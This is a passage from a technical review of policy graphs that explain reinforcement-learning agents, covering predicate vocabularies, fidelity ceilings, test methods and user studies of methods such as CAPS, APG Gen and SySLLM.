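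The predicates allow 5 × 5 × 4 × 8 × 6⁶ = 37,324,800 combinations. If each run lasts 400 steps, as in training, the records can contain at most 600,000 of them, or 1.6%. The real gap is smaller, because most combinations are impossible. In a fixed kitchen, for example, the routes to the onions, the dishes and the serving counter are all determined by the cook's position and orientation.

An agent that follows the graph can reach a combination with no node. It then uses the action probabilities of a node that differs in one predicate, or picks an action at random if no such node exists. A combination has up to 48 such neighbors, and the rule treats them as equally similar. But a cook who stands at the pot with an onion should act differently from one who stands there with a dish.

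In this kind of graph, a poor choice of predicates makes the nodes, actions and arrows all less useful. In one kitchen, a counter separates the two cooks, so neither can make soup alone. Agents following the graph did well there only when it included the predicate for the partner's direction, though in most other kitchens they could manage without predicates about the partner.

A vocabulary can also encode part of the solution to the agent's task. Finding the fastest route to the pot is part of the cook's task, and six of the ten predicates already give the next move on such a route. If a graph predicts the cook's movements well, much of that accuracy may come from the program that calculates those routes.

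### The ceiling on fidelity

Before drawing any graph, a builder can calculate the highest fidelity a vocabulary of predicates allows, meaning how often a summary using only those predicates could match the agent's action. In a made-up example from Mountain Car, 100 recorded states fit the description "at the bottom, moving right slowly". A deterministic agent pushes right in 60 of them and left in 40, depending on the car's exact position and speed. The summary has to give the same action for all 100, so the best it can do is "push right", which matches the agent in 60.

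Choosing at random doesn't help. A summary that gives "right" 60% of the time and "left" 40% of the time matches the agent in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the states, which is below the best possible result of 60% for this combination, or cell.

The same reasoning applies to every cell, so the ceiling for the whole vocabulary is

maximum fidelity = Σ P(c) × max P(a | c)

Here P(c) is the share of states with predicate combination c, max P(a | c) is the share of those states in which the agent takes its most common action, and Σ adds up all the combinations. With two more made-up cells, the calculation looks like this:

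| Combination | States | Actions taken | Best possible matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| at the bottom, moving right slowly | 100 | 60 right, 40 left | 60 |
| on the left slope, moving right quickly | 60 | 54 right, 6 coast | 54 |
| high up on the left slope, moving left slowly | 40 | 40 coast | 40 |
| **Total** | **200** | | **154 (77%)** |

The table also shows where to improve the vocabulary, because the first cell accounts for 40 of the 46 unavoidable mismatches. Suppose a new predicate, "left of the lowest point", splits that cell into two groups of 50 states, one with 48 pushes to the right and the other with 38 pushes to the left. Together the two groups allow 86 matches, which raises the ceiling to 90%.

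Adding a predicate never lowers the limit on matches, but raises it only if the most common action differs between the parts. If the new predicate had produced one half with 35 pushes to the right and 15 to the left, and another with 25 of each, the limit would still be 60 matches. The reader would learn something about the agent from the predicate, but the best guess wouldn't change.

The effect on a reader depends on the type of graph:

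| Graph | Where the 100 states go | What the reader may see |
|---|---|---|
| APG Gen | Sorting by action puts 60 in one group and 40 in another | Two nodes with the same features and different actions |
| CAPS | CLTree may separate them by position, speed, action or value | Two nodes with the same label |
| One node per predicate combination | All 100 share a node | A deterministic agent that seems to act at random |

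The ceiling therefore limits the third graph itself. For the other two, it limits how well a person can predict the action in a new state from its predicates alone.

Ahmad Terra and colleagues faced the same problem in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, where they turn written descriptions of an agent into rules. One condition can lead to several actions, so they tried four scores for choosing among them. The best was the share of the condition's states in which the agent took the action. It picks the most common action, which is necessary to reach the ceiling. Another score, the share of the action's states that meet the condition, favors rare actions. If the agent pushes right in 600 states overall and left in 100, the 60–40 cell contains 10% of the pushes to the right and 40% of those to the left. The rule would then give "left" and match only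 40 of the cell's 100 states.

A vocabulary can have a high overall ceiling and still almost never identify one of the actions. In Mountain Car, Terra and colleagues' rules matched the agent on 87.9% of steps when each number had two levels, and on 91.6% with five. The share of each action's states in which the rules gave the right action, averaged over the actions, rose much more, from 62.7% to 91.6%. The rules would score about 62.7% if they got two actions right 94% of the time and the third never.

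The ceiling is also too high if the builder calculates it from few states. If an agent takes two actions equally often, regardless of the predicates, the true ceiling is 50%. But with ten recorded states per combination, the more common action covers about 62% of them on average, and with two states it covers 75%. If every state has its own combination, the calculated ceiling is 100%. To avoid this, the builder can choose each combination's action using one set of runs and count the matches in another.

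Even a summary that uses the exact state can't match every action of a stochastic policy. If the agent takes its most likely action 90% of the time in every state, no summary can be expected to match more than 90% of its actions. In a cell where the agent's actions split 60–40, the summary would then miss 40% of them, with 30 percentage points due to the vocabulary and 10 due to the agent's randomness. The builder can separate the two by querying the policy for its action probabilities.

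### What a vocabulary leaves out

A ceiling below 100% for a deterministic policy proves that something is missing, but it doesn't identify what.

The simplest omission is magnitude. "Moving quickly" covers every speed above a cutoff, and the agent may change its action somewhere within that range. Moving the cutoff to the speed where the agent changes its action would raise fidelity, but it can also change what the word means. Terra and colleagues give an example for one of their agents, which tilts the antennas of a phone network. An expert calls signal quality "high" above 13 decibels, but a cutoff of 10 might separate the agent's actions better. In their simulation, the agent earns a reward for signal quality when it is above 13 decibels. With the cutoff at 10, "high" would no longer mean "good enough to earn the reward".

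Some relationships are missing because nobody defined a predicate for them. APG Gen's difficulty with features that matter only in pairs is one case, but a relationship between two continuous numbers can be hard to express even when a graph keeps every combination of predicates. Suppose a car's height and speed both range from 0 to 1, all pairs are equally common, and the agent coasts whenever the two add up to more than 1. If the builder divides each number into k equal levels, the border between the two actions cuts k of the k² cells in half. The ceiling is then 1 − 1/(2k):

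| Vocabulary | Combinations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| two levels each | 4 | 75% |
| five levels each | 25 | 90% |
| ten levels each | 100 | 95% |
| one predicate, "height plus speed is more than 1" | 2 | 100% |

More levels approximate the relationship but make the graph much larger. The single predicate represents it exactly, but someone has to come up with that predicate first.

Predicates that describe only the present leave out history. A cleaning robot with an internal memory may turn left the first time it passes through a corridor and right the second time. Predicates about the corridor can't distinguish the two visits, so we need one about the past, such as "has already cleaned the left room". *Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general solution, a prefix tree in which each node stands for the whole sequence of behaviors so far, so we no longer have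 to assume that only the present node matters. Prefix trees can be much larger than ordinary graphs. For a robot that can add three ingredients to a pot in any order, an ordinary graph needs three nodes for the ingredients, while a prefix tree needs 3 + 6 + 6 = 15.

Rare conditions can be left out even if the vocabulary has words for them. FIRM gives rare features low scores, and later steps can remove more. Terra and colleagues keep only the most common predicate combinations in each cluster, covering up to 70% of its states. In their tests, this setting matched the agent best, better than keeping everything, but it can remove nearly a third of the cases, starting with the most unusual. Bauer and colleagues hide branches of a prefix tree that fewer than 2% of runs follow. In a set of 60 runs, like those in their user study, one run is 1.7% of the total, so a failure that happened once, at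 the end of its own branch, would be hidden in the default view.

The hardest omission to repair is a concept that the network uses but no one has named. Domènech i Vila and colleagues queried their graph to find out why a cook holding a dish didn't move up. The output listed similar states in which the agent does move up, along with the predicates that differ, but the researchers still couldn't tell why the agent made its choice. They could only guess at a strategy, and they noted that the agent might simply have chosen poorly. The agent could have been responding to some pattern in the two cooks' movements that the ten predicates don't describe, but the graph contains no evidence for or against this.

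### Behavior is not computation

Even with a perfect vocabulary of features, a policy graph doesn't show how a network chooses its actions. The graph is built from states, actions, next states and, in some methods, values, so two networks that act alike everywhere can produce identical graphs, even if one plans a route and the other has memorized every move. Changing a feature and querying the policy again shows whether that feature affects the action, but not how.

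Studying that requires looking inside the network. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, do this with a graph whose nodes are neurons. Their main example is a taxi agent that must deliver passengers before its fuel runs out. They proceed as follows:

1. A model checker, a program that calculates exact probabilities from a formal model of a task, finds the states relevant to a goal such as finishing two jobs.
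2. The researchers run the network on those states and record how strongly each neuron activates.
3. They connect pairs of neurons and weight each connection by the correlation between their activations.
4. They rank the neurons with PageRank, which gives a high score to nodes with strong connections to other high-scoring nodes.

The graph's connections have no direction and carry no actions, so a reader can't follow the taxi's behavior through it. But Gross and Spieker also used the ranking to experiment on the network itself. For finishing two jobs, the top-ranked input features were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed. Cutting the network's connections from those inputs lowered the chance of finishing two jobs from 1 to 0.25, as one would expect if the taxi picked one of the four possible destinations at random. For finishing one job, the top inputs included the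 fuel level, and cutting the connections from those inputs reduced the chance of success to zero.

These cuts show that the network depends on the inputs, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. They support the ranking less well, because Gross and Spieker describe no cuts to low-ranked inputs, which might have done just as much damage. The data set for one job also has only 12 states, so few that many neurons will rise and fall together without having related roles.

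Neuron graphs also need labels from outside the network. Gross and Spieker can use the label "fuel" because that input already has a name. For the hidden neurons, they can report that the most important one for a single job is in the first hidden layer and the most important one for two jobs is in the third, but not what either neuron means. They also have to choose the goal, or the definition of a critical state, that determines which states are selected.

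### Setting thresholds from the agent's actions

A builder can use the agent's behavior to set the cutoffs between levels such as "low", "medium" and "high". For each feature, Terra and colleagues train a small decision tree to predict the agent's action from that feature alone, then use the tree's cutoffs as the boundaries between levels. A limit on the number of leaves sets the maximum number of levels.

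The tree chooses cutoffs to reduce Gini impurity, the chance that two states drawn at random from a group have different actions. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an agent's speed takes whole-number values from 1 to 10, and it accelerates at speeds up to 7 and brakes at higher speeds. Before any cut, the impurity is 1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.42. A cut at the median, 5.5, reduces the average impurity to 0.24, while the tree's cut at 7.5 reduces it to 0. Fidelity can be at most 80% with the median cut and 100% with the tree's cut.

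In all four environments Terra and colleagues tested, rules based on the trees' cutoffs matched the agent more often than rules based on medians, by 1.6 to 15.2 percentage points. Terra and colleagues chose the cutoffs and measured the match on the same recorded steps, which favors the trees. But fitting a few cutoffs to 10,000 steps is unlikely to explain a gap of 15 points.

A vocabulary can be too coarse to describe a policy at all. With two levels per number, Mountain Car has only four combinations. Hayes and Shah's earlier method of describing policies produced no description there, apparently because some action occurred in all four, and a condition that covers every case can't show when an action is taken.

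Adding levels improves fidelity until there is too little data for each combination of levels. Averaged over the four environments, fidelity rose from 74.7% with two levels to 80.2% with five, then fell slightly to 79.4% with seven. Cartpole has four numbers per state, so two levels give 16 combinations and seven give 2,401. Ten thousand steps therefore provide an average of 625 states per combination with two levels, but only about four with seven.

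The method's weakness is that it evaluates one feature at a time. In the earlier example of the robot with a key and a door, suppose the robot opens the door when the colors match and turns back when they don't. Each action is equally common for either key color and for either door color, so neither tree produces a useful cutoff. The trees also use only the next action, so they aren't designed to separate states that differ only in what the agent does later, such as the two kinds of "make item 4" state in PrereqWorld. Thresholds from this method are therefore better suited to describing what the agent does now than to predicting what it will do several steps ahead.

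### Grouping by the policy's own embeddings

Bauer and colleagues postpone the choice of words until after the grouping. They study robot arms that learned tasks such as setting a table, mostly from camera images. These policies imitate human demonstrations instead of learning from rewards, so the method needs no value function. Part of each policy's network, the observation encoder, turns what the robot observes into a list of numbers called an embedding. The graph comes from these numbers in five steps:

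1. Record the embedding at every moment of every run, and average it over short stretches of time to reduce noise.
2. Compress the lists with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep similar points close together.
3. Form clusters with K-means. Each cluster is a behavior and becomes a node.
4. Join consecutive stretches that belong to the same cluster, and count how often each behavior leads to another, to success or to failure.
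5. Show sample images from each cluster to a vision-language model, which writes a caption. In a second pass, the model checks the captions against one another and corrects them.

This approach can separate situations that no person thought to distinguish, and it works on images, where predicates would be hard to write by hand. As in CAPS, the wording is added last, so a poor caption can't change the nodes or arrows. But a caption describes what the sample images have in common, which may not be what made their embeddings similar. If the encoder groups scenes by the angle of the light, the caption could still be "reaching for the bowl".

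The embeddings also come from the part of the network that processes observations, before it chooses an action, so two scenes can have similar embeddings but lead to different movements. The arrows show changes from one behavior to the next, not individual actions, so a reader can't look up the robot's next movement or calculate fidelity in the usual way. Each node does show the success rate of the runs that passed through it, which is useful for finding failures.

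Bauer and colleagues tested whether clusters match the stages of a task, which they estimated from when the gripper opened and closed. On a score from 0 to 1 that counts only close matches, policy embeddings averaged 0.23, compared with 0.13 for the robot's own position readings and 0.11 for features from a general-purpose image model. Even the policy embeddings rarely reproduced the stages precisely. They also scored lower when compressed with UMAP (0.16) than when left uncompressed (0.26). The researchers still use UMAP because they find its graphs easiest to read. They tested only three data sets, so neither the scores nor their impression of readability is enough to decide whether UMAP is the better choice.

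*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents. It clusters their steps into shared states and draws each run as a path between those states.

### Summaries written by a language model

The SySLLM system, which Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir described in 2025, produces a written summary instead of a graph of nodes and arrows. The 2026 version, described in *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), first turns each recorded step into text. Hand-written rules describe the visible objects and their positions relative to the agent, and translate each action into words. A language model reads these captions along with a description of the task, and writes a summary of the agent's strategy. If the records are too long, it summarizes them in parts and then summarizes the summaries. The system generates several candidates and picks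 one at a medium distance from their average meaning, to balance general patterns with specific details.

The captioning rules determine which features are described to the language model. In Crafter, a Minecraft-style survival game, they cover the agent's inventory, health, surroundings and achievements. If the rules leave out a property, the model has no direct evidence about it. Admoni and colleagues acknowledge that each task needs its own captions and that more complex environments will require models that can interpret images.

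Within those limits, the language model can find patterns that nobody defined in advance, including patterns over time that a list of predicates about the present state would leave out. For example, one summary describes an agent that opens a red door before a blue one, and another describes an agent that keeps following the wall on its right.

Readers can't trace a sentence in a SySLLM summary back to a count. For an agent that crosses a grid with walls, the summary included the claim that the agent frequently checks for walls in its path and on adjacent tiles, and every expert who reviewed the summary rejected this claim. The task description in the prompt may contribute to such errors, because the language model can use it to describe what a sensible agent would do, even if the records don't show that behavior.

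In Crafter, one of the summarized agents picks every action at random, with equal probability. The published points from its summary describe its behavior as "predictable" and mention that it often does nothing, although it chooses that action no more often than any other. They also attribute its failed crafting attempts to a poor understanding of the requirements. Most of the points still agreed with what experts wrote after watching the agent, since a random agent does look incompetent. In a CAPS graph of the same agent, built from enough recorded steps, each node would show all the actions with about the same probability, and a reader could see that the agent has no strategy.

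## Testing the graph against the agent

Each arrow in a policy graph is a prediction, so a builder can test the graph by running the agent again and counting how often the predictions are correct. The measured accuracy depends on which predictions the builder checks and in which states.

### The 2019 experiments

Topin and Veloso ran three experiments, all in PrereqWorld. They generated 100 random instances for each point on their charts, and in the first two experiments they tested each instance on 1,000 states or runs. The policies came from value iteration, a method that recalculates the value of every state until the values stop changing. APG Gen therefore worked from exact values and the best possible policy, and a trained neural network rarely provides either.

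The first experiment tested whether APG Gen can identify the important features of a state when its sample leaves out many states. The instances had 15 items, so each state had 15 features. With 10% of the unfinished states in the sample, APG Gen classified over 93% of features correctly as important or unimportant, which is about one mistake per state. With 80% of the states, it classified 98.7% correctly, or about one mistake in every five states, whether or not the environment was random. These percentages lack a baseline. If only two of the 15 features mattered in a typical state, a program that called every feature unimportant would be right 87% of the time.

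In the second experiment, Topin and Veloso gave APG Gen half of the unfinished states of a 15-item instance and used it to forecast the chance of each action several steps ahead. They then measured how closely the forecasts matched the true probabilities, presumably by their overlap. If the agent makes item 4 in 70% of cases and item 3 in 30%, a forecast of 50% for each overlaps with the truth by 80%. In deterministic instances, the forecasts were consistently correct. In two versions where ingredients are sometimes not used up, agreement fell steadily as the forecasts reached further ahead, but never collapsed.

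Topin and Veloso conclude that the Markov assumption is reasonable. It may be for this task, but it would have been useful to compare the graph with a forecast that ignored the starting state and used only the overall frequency of each action. Far enough ahead, a graph that can no longer predict the agent's state forecasts its actions no better than this baseline.

The third experiment measured the size of the graphs. The number of states rose from 32 in the smallest instances to 1,073,741,824 in the largest, while the number of nodes grew less than linearly with the number of items. Topin and Veloso infer that size depends more on how many actions the agent needs than on how many states exist. But some of the compactness resulted from their choice of instances. They accepted only those that take about two actions per item, so that value iteration would finish in a reasonable time.

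Without that limit, PrereqWorld may not compress at all. Suppose there are 30 items, each item requires all the higher-numbered ones, and making an item always uses up the ones it requires. An agent that starts with nothing then needs 2²⁹ actions, or about 537 million, to make item 1, and it passes through every unfinished state exactly once. Each of those states is a different number of actions from the end, so an exact graph would need a separate node for each.

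### CAPS against two rivals

McCalmone and colleagues compared CAPS with APG Gen and with the clustering method of Zahavy and colleagues. To measure fidelity, they ran the agent for about 2,000 steps in each of five environments, counted how often the graph's action matched the agent's, and averaged the results over ten graphs per method. CAPS matched or beat both other methods in four environments, and APG Gen had the highest fidelity in the fifth.

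The conference paper and the 2023 journal version by Liu and colleagues disagree about which environments these were.

| | 2022 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Environments in both versions | Blackjack, Cliffworld, Mountain Car | Blackjack, Cliffworld, Mountain Car |
| Other environments | Cartpole, Lunar Lander | Gridworld, Taxi |
| Where APG Gen won | "Gridworld" | Cliffworld |

Gridworld isn't on the 2022 list, but the 2022 paper's appendix describes Cliffworld as a standard gridworld, so the two names probably refer to the same task. The change in environments matters more than the name, because three of the five environments in 2022 had continuous states and only Mountain Car does in the 2023 list. Liu and colleagues note that the field has no standard set of environments for comparing explanations.

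Both papers attribute the exception to the agent's policy in that environment, which is so nearly deterministic that APG Gen can memorize which action goes with each state. In Cliffworld, the agent goes up one square, walks right along the edge of the cliff, and comes down at the goal. On a grid 12 squares wide, that route has 13 steps, so a test of 2,000 steps would repeat it about 150 times. A perfect score would show only that the graph has the right action for 13 states.

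The comparison also put the rival methods at a disadvantage. The agents were trained with PPO, an algorithm that produces stochastic policies, while APG Gen assumes a deterministic one. McCalmone and colleagues tested agents trained with DQN, which produces deterministic policies, but only with CAPS, whose fidelity was similar for both kinds of agent. Both rivals also need hand-written features for a task like Mountain Car, so their scores depend partly on how well the CAPS researchers wrote those features.

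### What fidelity hides

A graph can have high fidelity because the agent nearly always does the same thing. Suppose a self-driving car drives on in 950 of 1,000 steps and brakes in the other 50.

| Graph | Driving steps right | Braking steps right | Fidelity | Average of the two actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One node, "drive on" | 950 of 950 | 0 of 50 | 95% | 50% |
| Larger graph that predicts braking slightly too often | 890 of 950 | 50 of 50 | 94% | 97% |

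The one-node graph has the higher fidelity, although it never predicts that the car will brake. The last column averages the success rates for the two actions, so it shows this failure.

Tests of xSRL graphs, which mark whether the agent's task policy or its safety policy made each decision, had a similar result. Shefin and colleagues report that one such graph identified the correct policy on 94.7% of steps. They explain that the task policy took most of that agent's actions, so a graph with "task decision" on every arrow might have scored about as well. The same graph matched the agent's action on only 31.7% of steps.

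When a policy is random, fidelity can fail to distinguish a correct graph from a wrong one. If an agent goes left or right with equal chance in every state, an exact graph has a probability of 0.5 on each arrow, and an action drawn from it matches the agent's half of the time. A graph in which the agent always goes left also matches half of the time. Comparing the probabilities instead, as Topin and Veloso did in their second experiment, gives the exact graph a score of 100% and the wrong one 50%.

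Rare states barely affect the fidelity score. A state that comes up once in 1,000 steps appears about twice in a test of 2,000 steps. If the graph is wrong there every time, its fidelity drops by 0.1 percentage points. At a fidelity of 90%, chance typically moves the result by about 0.7 points between tests, and by more if successive steps resemble each other. The error would be too small to distinguish from chance variation, even if that state were the only one in which the agent crashes.

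Finally, fidelity checks only the next action, not the probabilities of later moves. The three-node graph of the four-item example has a fidelity of 100% because APG Gen first groups states by action. But for runs that start from an even mix of the states in the "make item 4" node, the graph's forecast overlaps with the agent's behavior by only 50% at the second and third steps and 37.5% at the fourth. With the exact four-node graph, the overlap is 100% at every step.

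### Letting the graph play

A harder test is to use the graph as the agent and see how well it does the task. Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao did this with Cartpole in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method* (2021), where a run succeeds if the pole stays up for 200 steps. They trained 105 agents, 15 at each of seven lengths of training, and recorded 2,000 runs of each. For every agent they built a graph with one node per combination of predicates, starting from the ten predicates that Hayes and Shah had used. In each state, the graph-based agent takes the action that the original agent took most often in the matching node.

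The first graphs let the pole fall or the cart leave the track in a large share of runs. Climent and colleagues traced these failures to a situation that none of the ten predicates described, in which the trained agents could hold the pole steady at a slight tilt by keeping the cart moving. Adding two predicates, "stuck left" and "stuck right", fixed the problem. (As printed, they apply only when the pole's angular velocity is exactly zero, which almost never happens with unrounded numbers, so the program probably used a tolerance.) Climent and colleagues doubt that human checks are enough, because explanations from the first graphs could still have sounded sensible to a human expert.

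They then compared five ways of choosing the action:

| Who chooses the action | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 78.65% |
| Graph | 78.16% |
| Original agent or graph, at random at each step | 72.95% |
| Original agent or a random action, at random at each step | 5.54% |
| Always a random action | 0% |

The mixtures are a clever way to test whether the graph's actions are compatible with the original agent's. Random actions on half of the steps ruin almost every run, so the graph's actions must mostly be compatible. Still, the mixture does worse than either the agent or the graph alone, possibly because the two balance the pole in slightly different ways and switching between them makes it somewhat less stable.

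The agent and the graph had nearly equal success rates, but their individual runs differed in many ways. Climent and colleagues ran all the policies from the same random starting points and compared how they moved. The correlation between agent and graph was 0.55 for the pole's movement but only 0.26 for the movement of the cart, which the agent controls directly. The graph also failed early more often, around steps 25 to 50, probably because its coarse predicates make it worse at recovering when the pole leans far over.

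For agents with 10,000 to 40,000 steps of training, the graph succeeded in over 80% of runs, while the original agents stayed below 80%. Climent and colleagues take this as a sign that the graph generalizes well. This is useful for building a better controller, but it is a fault when the goal is to predict where the original agent will fail, because the graph doesn't reproduce some of the agent's mistakes.

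In *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, Domènech i Vila and colleagues applied the test to the two-cook kitchen game and found that one kitchen's graph needs the predicate for the partner's direction. Reward is harder to interpret in this game because both cooks receive the same points, 20 for a delivered soup and 3 or 5 for steps along the way. In one of the five kitchens, each side has everything a cook needs, so a graph-based cook that stood still would receive every point a competent partner earned. A builder who tests a graph in a team should therefore also count what each agent does, or choose a task that no agent can do alone.

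### When fidelity and reward disagree

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* describes a broader set of tests. Terra and colleagues designed them for written rules, but they carry over to a labeled graph:

- Coverage is the share of recorded states that meet the conditions of at least one rule. For any other state, the program uses the rule with the nearest condition. In a graph, the equivalent gap is a state that belongs to no node.
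- Duplicates are conditions that appear under more than one action, like two nodes with the same label and different actions.
- Fidelity includes the overall match with the agent and the average success rate per action.
- Performance is the reward that the rules earn when they control the agent's task.

Improving one measure can worsen another. On average across four environments, using seven levels per number instead of two reduced the duplicates from 2.9 to 0.3. But it also raised the share of states without a rule from 2.1% to 6.7%, because finer conditions leave more gaps.

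Fidelity was a poor guide to performance. In Cartpole, rules with two levels per number matched the agent on about 73% of steps but earned only 17.4% of the highest recorded reward. When Terra and colleagues replaced cutoffs at the median with cutoffs from decision trees, fidelity rose from 72.4% to 74.0%, but the share of the highest reward fell from 20.1% to 14.7%. They explain that a few wrong actions in critical states can decide the outcome. For example, a graph that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps has a fidelity of 99% but a 13% chance of lasting 200 steps.

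Mistakes matter less in Mountain Car. With five levels, the rules reached the goal in at least some runs, which lasted 69% of the maximum length on average. Rules with two levels did almost as well, at 70%, despite their much lower average success rate per action. The car can apparently reach the goal even if the rules often get one of the three actions wrong.

In the antenna-tilting task, the rules with the lowest fidelity earned the most:

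| Controller | Match with the agent | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | – | 11.08 |
| Two levels, adjusted to reduce duplicates | 70.43% | 10.88 |
| Hayes and Shah's method, two levels | 72.02% | 10.54 |
| Six levels, adjusted to raise fidelity | 80.17% | 10.10 |
| Six levels, no adjustment | 78.86% | 9.94 |

These differences are small, and the results include no controller that leaves the antennas alone or moves them at random. If such a controller also earned about 10, the rewards would be little help in judging the rules. The table still shows that reward can't substitute for fidelity. A builder would choose the two-level rules to replace the agent, but the six-level rules, which have the higher match, to predict its next action.

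### The accuracy of risk estimates

If a graph's nodes carry extra numbers, those numbers need a separate test. Shefin and colleagues tested xSRL in Navigation 2 by running each agent for about 2,000 steps and averaging the results over five graphs. For risk and reward, they report a normalized root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large errors.

| Agent | Actions matched | Risk error | Reward error |
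|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety policy | 63.4% | 44.5% | 30.4% |
| Same agent, with interference in its actions | 42.8% | 43.1% | 39.2% |
| Separate safety policy (AdvExRL) | 34.25% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| Separate safety policy (RRL-MF) | 31.7% | 48.4% | 27.4% |
| Trained for task and safety together (SQRL) | 32.4% | 62.8% | 25.6% |

The paper's introduction gives the error in the risk estimates as less than 33.5%, but in the paper's results this holds for only one of the five agents. The error is highest for SQRL, at nearly twice that figure. SQRL also has the lowest reward error, so a graph can estimate reward well and risk badly.

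The low scores for actions are harder to judge. Actions in Navigation 2 are continuous, so the score depends on how different two movements can be and still count as a match. As the categories went from wide to very narrow, scores would fall from high for almost any graph to low for all of them.

The risk errors also measure only part of what a supervisor needs to know, because they are calculated against a trained network's estimates. If the network underestimates the danger everywhere, the node figures can match its estimates perfectly and still be far too low. Detecting this would require comparing the figures with the agent's actual collisions.

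### A test plan for a builder

A builder can run these tests roughly in order of cost and repair the graph whenever it fails one.

1. Build the graph from one set of runs and test it on another, with starting states as varied as the task allows. Dividing the steps of a single run at random isn't enough, because neighboring steps are often almost identical.
2. Count the states that belong to no node and the pairs of nodes that share a label but not an action.
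3. Compare the graph's fidelity with that of always guessing the most common action. If the guess scores 95% and the graph 97%, the graph has removed only 40% of the errors. List the success rate for each action as well, and for a random policy compare probabilities instead of single actions.
4. Forecast the agent's actions three and ten steps ahead and compare the forecasts with what the agent does. This tests the arrows.
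5. Test rare and critical states separately. If the graph is right in 100 independently chosen states of one kind, its error rate in such states is probably below 3%.
6. Let the graph control the task, and run the original agent and a random one from the same starting states. Compare the routes and the failures as well as the rewards.
7. Check any risk figure against real outcomes. If a node shows a 10% chance of failure, start 200 runs from states in that node, chosen as often as they occur in normal runs. About 20 should fail. Anything from 12 to 28 is within the normal range of chance, but 40 failures would mean that the figure is wrong.

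## Testing whether people understand the graph

A graph can match an agent closely and still be useless to a person who can't find the agent's current situation in it. Topin and Veloso's 2019 paper reports no test with people. Madumal and colleagues noted in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that the paper evaluated the graphs only by computation, and that judging whether they work would require experiments with people.

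The researchers' own study gives some reason to expect graphs to help. Thirty people watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II and explained the agents' behavior in their own words. Most of the 240 explanations linked the current action to a later one it makes possible, such as training soldiers now to attack soon. A policy graph contains links of this kind, though people have to be able to read them.

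### The first CAPS study

McCalmone and colleagues tested CAPS on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each worker saw a description of Mountain Car, a single frame from a run, and either a CAPS graph, a 2019 graph, a graph made with the method of Zahavy and colleagues, or no graph at all. Workers with a graph answered two questions:

- **Node:** which node of the graph matches the frame?
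- **Action:** what will the agent probably do next?

Workers without a graph answered only the action question. The researchers picked three frames by hand, with the car on the left slope, at the bottom and on the right slope, and used the same three for every group. No worker saw more than one kind of graph. The researchers admitted only experienced workers with high approval ratings. A timer kept workers on the node question for at least 60 seconds and on the action question for at least 30. Workers earned 50% extra for one correct answer or double pay for two.

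| Graph | Answers | Average time | Node right | Action right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 37 s | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 130 s | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 115 s | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 114 s | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The 2022 paper reports 120 workers, but in the 2023 version Liu and colleagues report 163, the same as the number of answers. If 120 people gave 163 answers, some answered more than once, and the published tests overstate the significance of the results because they treat every answer as independent.

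Even so, the gap between CAPS and the other methods is unlikely to be due to chance. If the answers are independent, the 95% range for the rate of getting both questions right is roughly 55% to 81% with CAPS and 8% to 29% with the graph of Zahavy and colleagues. Moderate overlap between workers would widen these ranges, but not enough to make them meet.

### Where "80% against 10%" comes from

The abstracts of both CAPS papers give a larger difference. They say that people with a CAPS graph interpreted the agent correctly 80% of the time, compared with 10% for the next best method. These figures come from the 20 answers in each group that took the longest:

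| Both questions right | 20 longest answers | 30 longest answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPS | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 10% | 13% | 16% |
| Topin and Veloso | 5% | 3% | 3% |

The cutoff of 20 has no stated justification. Looking at slow answers separately can be reasonable, since some online workers click through a task without reading it, but the study already used timers and bonuses to discourage this. The cutoff also raises CAPS's score and lowers its closest rival's. With all answers included, CAPS did about four times as well as the next best graph, instead of eight times.

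McCalmone and colleagues write that people did better the longer they took, except with the 2019 graph. If doing better means getting both questions right, this is true only for CAPS. Of the 20 slowest workers with a CAPS graph, 16 got both right, compared with 16 of the other 26. With the graph of Zahavy and colleagues, two of the 20 slowest got both right, compared with five of the other 25. Extra time may have helped people who had labels to read, or the workers who understood the CAPS graph may have been the ones willing to spend time on it.

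### What the comparison cannot separate

CAPS differs from the 2019 method in how it groups states and in how it labels them. In the study, only the CAPS graph had labels in words. The graph of Zahavy and colleagues had pictures for its nodes, and the 2019 graph had neither, so only one worker in 39 found the right node in it. The researchers could have labeled both rival graphs with the same ten Mountain Car predicates. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the whole advantage of CAPS comes from its labels and that clustering with CLTree adds nothing for the reader.

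The action scores need care too, because the researchers revealed the correct node before they asked about the action. The 87% for CAPS therefore measures how well people read an action off the graph once they know where to look. From the published percentages, it is possible to work out how much finding the node mattered:

| Graph | Action right, among workers who found the node | Action right, among workers who had to be told |
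|---|---|---|
| Topin and Veloso | 1 of 1 | 10 of 38 (26%) |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 7 of 19 (37%) | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| CAPS | 32 of 36 (89%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

With CAPS, people who had missed the node did nearly as well as those who had found it, once they knew which node it was. With Zahavy and colleagues' graph, the workers who had found the node did worse than those who hadn't, though the numbers are small. Some of the workers who had found it were probably guessing.

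The share of workers who got both answers right is a better measure than the action score, because it counts only those who found the node on their own before it was revealed.

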